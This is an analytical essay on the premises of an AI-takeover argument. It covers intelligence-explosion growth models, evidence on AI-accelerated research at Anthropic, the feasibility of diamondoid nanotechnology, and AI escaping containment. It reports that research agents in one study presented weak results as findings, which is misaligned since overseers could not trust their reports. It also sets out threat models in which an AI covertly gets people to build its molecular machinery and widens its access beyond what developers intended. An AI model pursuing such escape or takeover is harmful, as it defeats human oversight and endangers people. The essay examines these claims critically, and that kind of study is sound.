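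Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally, so that effort grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, doubling A raises effort by only about 41%. Even with λ = 1.2, the exponents add up to 0.6, and each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the last. In the worst case, every experiment needs a certain amount of computer time that no cleverness can replace, so effort stops growing. With φ = 0, A then rises by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

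| Case (φ = 0, first doubling takes one year) | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2, effort proportional to A | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| λ = 1, effort proportional to A | 1 year | 10 years |
| λ = 0.8, effort proportional to A | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| λ = 1.2, computing power fixed and half of what matters | 12 years | 47 years |
| Computing power fixed and irreplaceable | 512 years | 1,023 years |

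Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Depending on the assumptions, this takes six years or a millennium.

Which row is closest to the truth depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing power changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, computing power becomes a tighter bottleneck as AI improves. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, but it would be expensive.

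Proponents can reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI could notice a bug before a run starts, learn more from small models, or stop a failing run early. Proponents can also point out that computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold per year, and more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. Adding chips strengthens the loop but also makes it slower and easier to see, because it then depends on chip factories, power stations and investors. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

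Another limit is that some software improvements pay off only in very large models. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues imagine that capability equals the training computing power multiplied by either A or that same computing power, whichever is smaller. Better software raises A, which increases capability until A reaches the computing power. Further software improvements then have no effect until more computing power is available.

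AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects agents to do well at things they can test cheaply, such as the instructions and tools that surround a model. They should find it harder to improve pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because it costs a lot to learn whether a change will work at full scale. If two stages of training each use half the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would be rapid at first, like the start of an explosion, and then stall.

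### One project or the whole world

If AI accelerates its own development, it could matter a great deal whether this happens inside one project, which would leave everyone else behind, or across the whole economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later published as a book.

Hanson began by asking whether the reader would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it expects to outgrow the rest of the economy. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart hoped that a team with better computer tools would use them to build still better ones, which he called bootstrapping. Many of his ideas turned out to be right, but his team never got ahead of the computer industry. Other people copied the ideas, improved them and sold them.

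In an article from the same year, Hanson suggested that the world economy might one day double every week to every month, but he objects to the idea that one small project could achieve such growth alone. New technologies leak, companies buy from each other instead of inventing everything, and in Hanson's view, intelligence has many separate parts that no single team will perfect.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people using them. Each new tool helped a little, but the same human minds still had to think of the next one. An AI that redesigns itself improves the thing that does the improving, so tools are a poor precedent. The central question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is how much new thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to develop better hardware or designs. This is much the same question as whether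 φ + λ is greater than 1.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt Go from the rules alone, as evidence for his view. It had a simpler design than the earlier version that had beaten one of the world's best players, and it surpassed that version within three days. Hanson answered that success at one board game with clear rules is weak evidence about whether general intelligence is simple.

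Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has been clearly right so far. General systems have needed much less hand-built knowledge than Hanson's picture suggests. But they need huge amounts of computing power, and several companies are building them at once, which doesn't match Yudkowsky's description. It is still unclear how easily methods leak. When outside evaluators wrote up their study of Anthropic's research in November 2026, the company removed information from the write-up that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use its methods if they knew them, as Hanson would expect. It also thinks it can keep them secret, and if it can, a lead could grow.

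### Apes, energy and a missing idea

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns stay high near the human level comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor several million years ago, a short time for evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, but only humans have been to the moon. If such a small change in design produced such a large gain in ability, an AI slightly better than people might be capable of things people can't imagine.

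Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, concludes less from the comparison because he attributes much of the difference to culture. An AI trained on human writing already has much of this advantage, so it cannot gain that advantage again by becoming a little smarter.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers another reply: natural selection was not optimizing chimpanzees for technological ability, so it could easily miss a small change that would have improved that ability a lot. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such gains in smaller steps. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make the same jump, but it assumes that developers know which abilities to look for. Training bigger language models has produced large, unplanned improvements, which suggests that developers sometimes don't know. The comparison with chimpanzees shows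 at most that large returns are possible somewhere below the human level, and it provides no evidence about returns above that level.

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues that there is little room to improve on the brain's efficiency. He calculates that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy-efficient computing, because every reliable operation and every signal along a wire needs a minimum amount of energy. He also thinks the brain learns about as efficiently as its hardware allows. If he is right, an AI could not become a thousand times more capable overnight by rewriting its software on the same computers.

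Others dispute the physics, but the argument can hold even if Cannell is right. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, but a company can build a computer the size of a warehouse. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips were a hundred times less efficient than neurons, it could still do the work of 50,000 brains. But if progress has to come from larger hardware, it takes years of construction, so the version of the argument in which AI improves overnight fails.

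Steven Byrnes expects the overnight version, or something close to it, for a different reason. He believes brains use a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks language models lack it and get their abilities largely from imitating people. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once somebody builds a system around this core that does anything impressive, superintelligence will be no more than about 30 person-years of research away. The AI would hardly need to improve itself, since people would already have done most of the work by finding the core.

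The growth model can't represent this, because it assumes that A changes smoothly. The evidence for Byrnes's prediction is the same as his evidence about the neocortex, which looks uniform and lets a child learn from far less data than a language model needs. But new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace and take years of tinkering to overtake them. The prediction is also hard to test, since he expects little warning. If systems developed from today's language models could do open-ended science as well as people, that would count heavily against it.

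If a simple core exists, an AI that can redesign a mouse's neocortex has probably found it, and the AI's owners could build a learning system around that core without improving the AI first.

### What AI already does for AI research

The third premise used to be a matter of theory only. By late 2026 there was direct evidence, most of it from one company.

Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal messages and other records of its AI research and found that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in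 more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

The index has risen steeply, but it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. An AI could lead a quarter of all tasks because those tasks are the easy ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that such measurements have no standard method, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work risks error.

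Anthropic's safety policy sets a separate threshold for speed, which is reached when AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. So according to Anthropic, AI had taken over a large share of the research without doubling its speed. This is quite possible if the remaining tasks limit the overall pace.

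Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give some idea of what those remaining tasks are. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, additional money for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper, and who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

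The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats but did not change the research. They spent less than half of their $3,000 budget. The team repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

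Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result still suggests a weakness that ordinary tests would miss. Agents often beat human experts when a program can score each attempt, but they did badly here, where they had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

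### The November assessment

On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

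METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and had access to the scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. The two figures differ either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

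METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thinks other factors played a large part at the start. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with an older model. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is hard to take literally, because a twelvefold gain in everyone's output should have sped up progress by much more than a factor of two. Either people overestimate the help they get, or something other than their work limits the pace.

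METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

The assessment's largest weakness is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but says that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

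METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) revisits Anthropic's earlier claim and finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The documentation for its newest released model, dated 9 November, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's August finding therefore no longer describes the company, though it may still apply to the models it has released.

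### Is the loop strong enough?

Research that goes twice as fast is not yet research that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to tell the two apart. In their version of the growth model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the percentage growth in A for each 1% growth in effort (λ / (1 − φ) in the symbols above)
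- the growth in research effort that comes from one more point on the ECI
- the number of ECI points that come from better software

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

They estimate the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5. The second would then have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. They test this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The productivity gain was roughly zero at the start of that period, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain around the end of it, which comes to 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true value is probably below 9%.

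This puts the strength of the loop at slightly under 0.6. In the same model, a loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. If its strength is s, growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times the rate without the loop. A strength of 0.5 doubles the rate and two thirds triples it, but the acceleration continues indefinitely only if the strength reaches 1. METR's twofold estimate is therefore about what a loop of roughly half the necessary strength would produce. A skeptic can accept everything in the November assessment and still expect progress to settle at a faster, steady rate.

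That would be a mistake if the strength is increasing, as Cunningham and colleagues think it is. At 15% per point, research productivity doubles in about five points. If the recent doubling in productivity reported by Anthropic's employees were real and came with a gain of less than about five points, the loop would already have passed the threshold. Self-reports can't establish this. One earlier study found that AI was then making experienced programmers slower, though they believed it was making them faster. A more convincing test would be to hold staff and computing power constant for a year and see whether progress still sped up, but companies are unlikely to agree to that.

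The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam has long doubted that the loop will get that far. He argued in a series of posts that designing a better mind may become harder faster than minds become better at designing, which corresponds to a strongly negative φ in the growth model. Hertling (2014) tried to rebut those posts in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. In a September 2026 post, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

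Naam's position was reasonable on the public evidence. The blogger thezvi expects self-improvement to arrive soon, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and Naam could not have seen those. The November assessment weakens his claim that nothing is happening, but not his argument about rising difficulty, since one year of faster progress is compatible with a φ that will slow progress later.

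Even a loop that passed the threshold might not produce the AI that the argument needs. Research on AI software consists largely of tasks that a program can score, and AI improves fastest at those. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI quickly gets better at optimizing algorithms, mathematics and code while its other abilities lag. Such a system could pass every test of AI research and still be a mediocre biologist. METR's estimate has the same limitation, because it covers well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning while trying to raise its scores, and that its other abilities would then follow. An AI that had already designed a mouse brain would not need that discovery, because it would have shown that it could do research that requires slow experiments and that a program can't score.

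## From design to working molecular machines

An AI that had made itself much better at research would still be software on somebody's computers. To build anything, it would need factories that people own and run. Proponents of the argument say molecular machines could end that dependence. A small device that assembled products from common molecules, including copies of itself, would let an AI build what it designed and gain power in the physical world without buying a factory or hiring workers.

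The machines' ability to copy themselves matters most. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, proposed machines that could double in number every hour, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Starting from one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, it would take 60 doublings to reach a tonne, or two and a half days at that rate. At one doubling a day, which is slower than some algae, it would take two months. In practice the machines would run short of energy or materials and slow down, but making the first one would still be far harder than making the millionth.

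Yudkowsky's scenario in *AGI Ruin* therefore has several stages. The AI designs proteins, persuades somebody to make them, uses them to build crude molecular machinery, and uses that machinery to build much stronger machines. It must finish every stage before people notice and stop it.

### Three things called nanotechnology

People use the word "nanotechnology" for at least three different things, and they often cite evidence about one in an argument about another.

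Laboratories routinely alter proteins, and drug companies grow engineered cells that make useful proteins, such as insulin. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Proteins and cells are soft, and nearly all of them work in water.

Drexler's machinery would be rigid and dry, with gears, bearings and conveyor belts made of diamond or something similarly stiff. It would make things by mechanosynthesis, which means positioning reactive molecules precisely so that they bond where the designer wants. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that nobody has built. It might fit on a desk, take in simple fuels such as natural gas or propane, and turn out large objects with every atom in its planned place. It would also need electricity and cooling.

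Proponents call the material "diamondoid", a word most chemists reserve for a family of cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen. Yudkowsky's scenario uses the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". A computational physicist who blogs as titotal searched for the phrase and, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), reports finding no scientific paper that uses it. The earliest use online was a 2021 post by Yudkowsky.

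Either kind of machinery could replicate itself. Bacteria do, and a nanofactory would if it could make another nanofactory, though it would still sit on a desk and depend on its supplies. A machine that roamed freely would have to find its own energy and materials. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* lists physical obstacles to such machines. For example, a machine that melted its building material, as a 3D printer does, could not keep one spot hot at such a small scale. One that needed a rare element would soon run out of it, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae. But a machine that was made mostly of carbon and didn't melt anything would avoid both problems.

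### The case that such machines are possible

Living cells are the best evidence that molecular machines can work. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells, has two "feet" and walks along a fibre, holding on with one foot while it moves the other. It takes up to 200 steps per second, each about 8 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) long, which gives it a top speed of about 1,600 nanometres per second. That is nearly 20,000 times faster than the "nanocars" chemists have built with wheels made of carbon cages, whose top speed titotal gives as 300 nanometres an hour.

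Cells also contain a general-purpose factory, the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and assembles whatever protein they describe. Some of those proteins make other materials, such as bone and wood. So cells show that molecular machines can move things, follow instructions and build copies of themselves.

The stronger claim is that engineers could go well beyond biology. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think evolution kept to proteins because a small change to a soft molecule often gives another useful molecule. Evolution also can't build anything that is useless until it is finished, so a tiny arm for placing atoms might never evolve even if it were easy to design. Aircraft are a precedent for exceeding biology, since they carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as any bird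 can and fly more than ten times as fast.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) uses standard physics to work out how very small rigid machines would behave. Its designs inspired a gear of about 3,500 atoms, smaller than the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Drexler chose cautious assumptions. For example, his computers use sliding rods because they were easier to analyse than electronics. Robert Freitas later applied the same approach to an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic pressure tank that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. A person with enough of these in their blood could hold their breath for about four hours.

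These calculations concern how a machine would work once built. Drexler compares them to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. The comparison is fair because engineers knew that a rocket could reach orbit long before they could build one, but they already had metals, fuels and workshops. Nobody has the equivalent for mechanosynthesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a flawless kilogram of diamond is much easier to describe than to make.

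### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether the machines were physically possible.

Smalley had objected in 2001 that an assembler would need "fingers" to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

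Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they would work in. If the machine relied on enzymes, he argued, it would need water, and chemistry in water can't produce a crystal of silicon, steel, or most other materials used in modern technology. Without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that researchers had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his nanofactory contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that such a device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its bits.

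In his last letter, Smalley compared pushing molecules together to make them react with pushing two people together to make them fall in love. He argued that the molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way. If a reaction gave the wrong product, Drexler would choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley thought very few reactions would turn out to work reliably.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that many also work in organic solvents. He also didn't show that mechanosynthesis breaks any physical law, so his claim that it is impossible goes too far. But his last point is serious, and Drexler's letters don't answer it. Drexler said his analysis had withstood ten years of scrutiny, but nobody can learn how many reactions would work just by scrutinizing a calculation. They have to try the reactions, in a laboratory or on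 a computer.

### What simulation costs

Since 1926, physicists have had the equation that governs chemical bonds. They can rarely solve it exactly, because electrons repel one another and the solution has to describe where each electron is in relation to all the others.

Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. It needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron, a million for two, and 1,000ⁿ for n electrons. Adamantane, the smallest diamondoid molecule, has 26 atoms and 76 electrons, so it would need 10²²⁸ numbers. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Chemists store this information much more efficiently, but the computing resources their exact methods need on ordinary computers still grow exponentially with the number of electrons.

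They therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. For a standard version of coupled cluster, a more accurate method, computing time grows with the seventh power. The times in the table assume that both methods take an hour for 20 atoms, which makes coupled cluster look faster than it is.

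| Number of atoms | Cost grows with the cube | Cost grows with the seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 200 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 3,500 (the gear) | 600 years | 570 billion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the accurate method handle only 2.7 times as many atoms in the same time. Chemists can slow the growth in computing time by treating distant atoms more crudely, but this adds errors. A commenter on titotal's post sees a circular problem, because an AI might need far more computing power than exists today to invent nanotechnology, and nanotechnology might be the way to get that power.

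Much of a molecular machine can be modeled without quantum calculations. A simple model of balls and springs describes well enough how a finished gear turns. Quantum calculations matter where bonds form or break, which happens during assembly. This helps explain why the field has detailed designs for parts but no method of making them.

The errors of the faster computational methods matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to overcome. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts, a small fraction of the energy of a typical bond, changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.2 changes it by about 2,400. Errors of this size are common in DFT. A chemist with a flask can often wait longer or heat the mixture, but an assembler has to make a long series of placements with almost no mistakes. If it placed atoms one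 at a time, failed once in a thousand attempts and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would have about a 3% chance of finishing the gear.

titotal works through a published simulation of about the simplest step there is, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. Attaching the pair was easy. But when the tool pulled away, the pair tended to come with it, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. With a germanium tip, the placement failed four times out of five, and with a silicon tip it failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tip worked every time. titotal doubts the later result, while a commenter thinks it could be right because the first calculation seems to have left out some of the atoms' vibrations. Two simulations of one step gave success rates of 20% and 100%, and nobody has done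 the experiment that would decide between them.

Proponents can cite AlphaFold in reply. Critics once told Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might need absurdly large computers to predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold, an ordinary AI system, later did it well. Protein folding is intractable in general, but natural proteins turned out to be much easier than the worst case. The same could be true of the reactions an assembler needs. But AlphaFold learnt from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI trained on DFT results instead would give answers faster than DFT but reproduce its errors.

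### What happened in the laboratory

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to find out whether Drexler's machines could work. They planned to have large numbers of tools assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone in the project was a theorist. titotal asked Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who led the project's only experimental team, what had happened.

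Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months. To know whether a tool has placed an atom, researchers need images of the surface before and after, and apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms of the relevant diamond surface. The team switched to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. titotal finds hardly any published work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013, although a commenter knows of two or three private companies pursuing it.

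This failure supports the objection better than the computing power needed for simulation does. The simulations covered the tool and the surface but not the microscope, so a faster computer would not have helped. But the project was small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large one could achieve. Meanwhile, other researchers have pushed single silicon atoms around a surface and built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere, though chemical changes in the surrounding liquid drive the arm.

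titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, Drexler's nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives. Moriarty had approved of the research while remaining sceptical of the goal. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes the underlying point more generally. Science depends on many facts that nobody can deduce from first principles, and it takes a long time to observe some of them. But Nielsen still expects superintelligence to speed science up greatly, partly because robots could collect data much faster than people do. He thinks it would remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

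A commenter objects that titotal's evidence concerns human researchers, while the disagreement is about superintelligence. The objection is partly fair, because titotal's main analysis covers the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, and the 60-year figure is for a field in which almost nobody works. That figure can't simply carry over to an AI with money and thousands of copies.

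### How much an AI could shorten the work

If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the experiments have to run in sequence, and 500 of them at a week each take nearly ten years. Faster thinking would barely shorten that, but if the AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only 50, it would finish in about a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this would happen. Their best guess is that the engineering is mostly a problem of thought and that the testing would not take very long. titotal expects many rounds of testing, because most practical engineering consists of finding out what went wrong last time. For instance, a colleague may have contaminated the samples, which theory alone would not reveal. Neither side can point to a comparable project that an AI has carried out, which makes this part of their disagreement the hardest to resolve.

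Proponents add that an AI could run experiments in parallel. With a hundred laboratories, it could test a hundred tip materials in the time it takes to test one. Parallel testing works when the AI already knows what the alternatives are. It wouldn't have helped Moriarty's team much, because every tip would have faced the same problem with the microscope. People would also have to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment unless the AI had a large automated laboratory, which somebody would have to build first. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping a project of that size.

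A patient AI might accept the delay. One commenter thinks months of work would be tolerable if the AI could stay hidden, but expects that over years it would face competition from other AIs, some of which might make their own premature attempts.

Biology offers a better way to save time because it provides working parts. Cells already replicate, ribosomes already follow instructions, and many experiments with bacteria take days. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that he, too, expected engineers to start with molecular machines in solution and use them to gain more control in stages. titotal doubts that this leads to diamond machinery, because a soft biological machine would not stop two tool tips from sticking together and would hold a tool less steadily than existing instruments do.

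If the AI could build only biological machines, they would need water and nutrients, and they couldn't make steel or computer chips. Engineered organisms could still be extremely dangerous, but they would do little to replace the factories and power stations that an AI depends on. The feasibility of the biological route therefore doesn't support everything proponents claim for the diamond route.

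If the company in the puzzle has grown a working mouse brain from the AI's plan, then the AI can specify how living cells should form a very complicated structure, and much of the biological route consists of problems like that. If the plan exists only on a computer, the company hasn't shown whether the AI can get from a design to working molecular machines.

The remaining reply is that an AI could use some other technology about as powerful instead. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they deliberately left nanotechnology out of the takeover scenario in their book. Commenters on titotal's post debate this reply using an analogy in which someone warns that a saboteur will sink a ship by blowing up its boilers. When an engineer shows that the boilers are safe, the person answers that the ship will sink anyway. One side says that the warning was always about the saboteur, so the boilers hardly matter.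 The other says that people choose their clearest example first, so they should become at least a little less confident when it fails.

The second side is right about this. One failed example doesn't refute the general claim that a much smarter opponent would find some way to win, but the claim becomes very hard to test if people would still hold it after every example had failed.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

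AI has made parts of the biological route faster. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington used it to design enzymes from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps, which earlier designers had found very difficult. A team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses. That success rate is impressive for such a complicated task, but the team could only find out which designs worked by testing them. Both teams also started from enormous collections of natural sequences, and designers of diamond machinery have nothing comparable.

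A general-purpose model has since done some biological research. Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built it a laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the group's first result in September and said that Claude had received "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 to examine more closely. One agent found a row of short repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats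 "genuinely intriguing".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system. According to the article, Anthropic claims only that Claude seems to have been the first to recognize the repeats and the second gene's protein as parts of a larger system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and discussed the work with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matches theirs. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated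 RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and its biologists have no access to them.

Both accounts could be true, since the agents might have found in public data what Mestre had found there earlier. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic let them examine its training data and the agents' records. If Mestre's drafts did influence the result, it is much weaker evidence of Claude's ability to make discoveries by itself.

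Even by Anthropic's account, the agents found a system that already existed in nature, which takes a different skill from designing a machine. Human scientists carried out all the experiments. The search took less than a day, but Anthropic still doesn't know what the system does and needs laboratory work to find out. Early tests suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the work.

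An AI without its own laboratory would need people to do that work, and a randomized trial has tested how much AI advice helps beginners. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on 153 people with little laboratory experience who attempted a series of biology tasks with or without AI help. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

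The trial counts against the idea that anyone can do advanced laboratory work with a chatbot's help. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date. Finally, it tested whether AI can make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill, and an AI that could get trained staff to do the work would not need beginners.

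## Getting out of containment

An AI that needs a laboratory, raw materials or more computing power has to get them from outside the computers it runs on. The fifth premise is that a capable AI with any useful channel to the world can widen that channel until it has much more access than its developers intended. A channel is anything through which the AI's output affects something outside, such as an answer that a person reads, a program that somebody runs or a request to another computer.

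Few people would deny that some AI will at some point get more access than it should. The argument also requires the AI to get far enough to do serious harm before anyone notices and stops it. So when an AI gets out, it matters how far it got and how long it had.

### Why useful output is a way out

An AI whose output nobody reads would be harmless but useless. Once its developers act on its advice, it affects the world through them, even if they keep it in a room without a network connection. For example, if the AI recommends a new drug and a company makes the drug, the company is carrying out the AI's plan.

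The danger of a communication channel depends on how much information the AI can send through it and how well people can check that information. If a mathematician asks for a proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. An AI that can only pick one of four prepared answers can communicate little of any plan of its own.

The company with the mouse brain can't protect itself in either way. A plan for one brain would list more than 200 billion connections. Someone who checked one per second without sleeping would need over 6,000 years, and would still not know what the connections did together. The company could grow the brain and test it, but would find only the problems somebody thought to look for.

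The less owners accept from an AI, the safer they can make it, but they will often want it most for problems they can't solve themselves, and the answers to those problems tend to be the hardest to check. A company that restricts its AI also risks losing to one that doesn't. Anthropic's 30,000 research agents already use software tools all day, and there are too many of them for people to watch individually.

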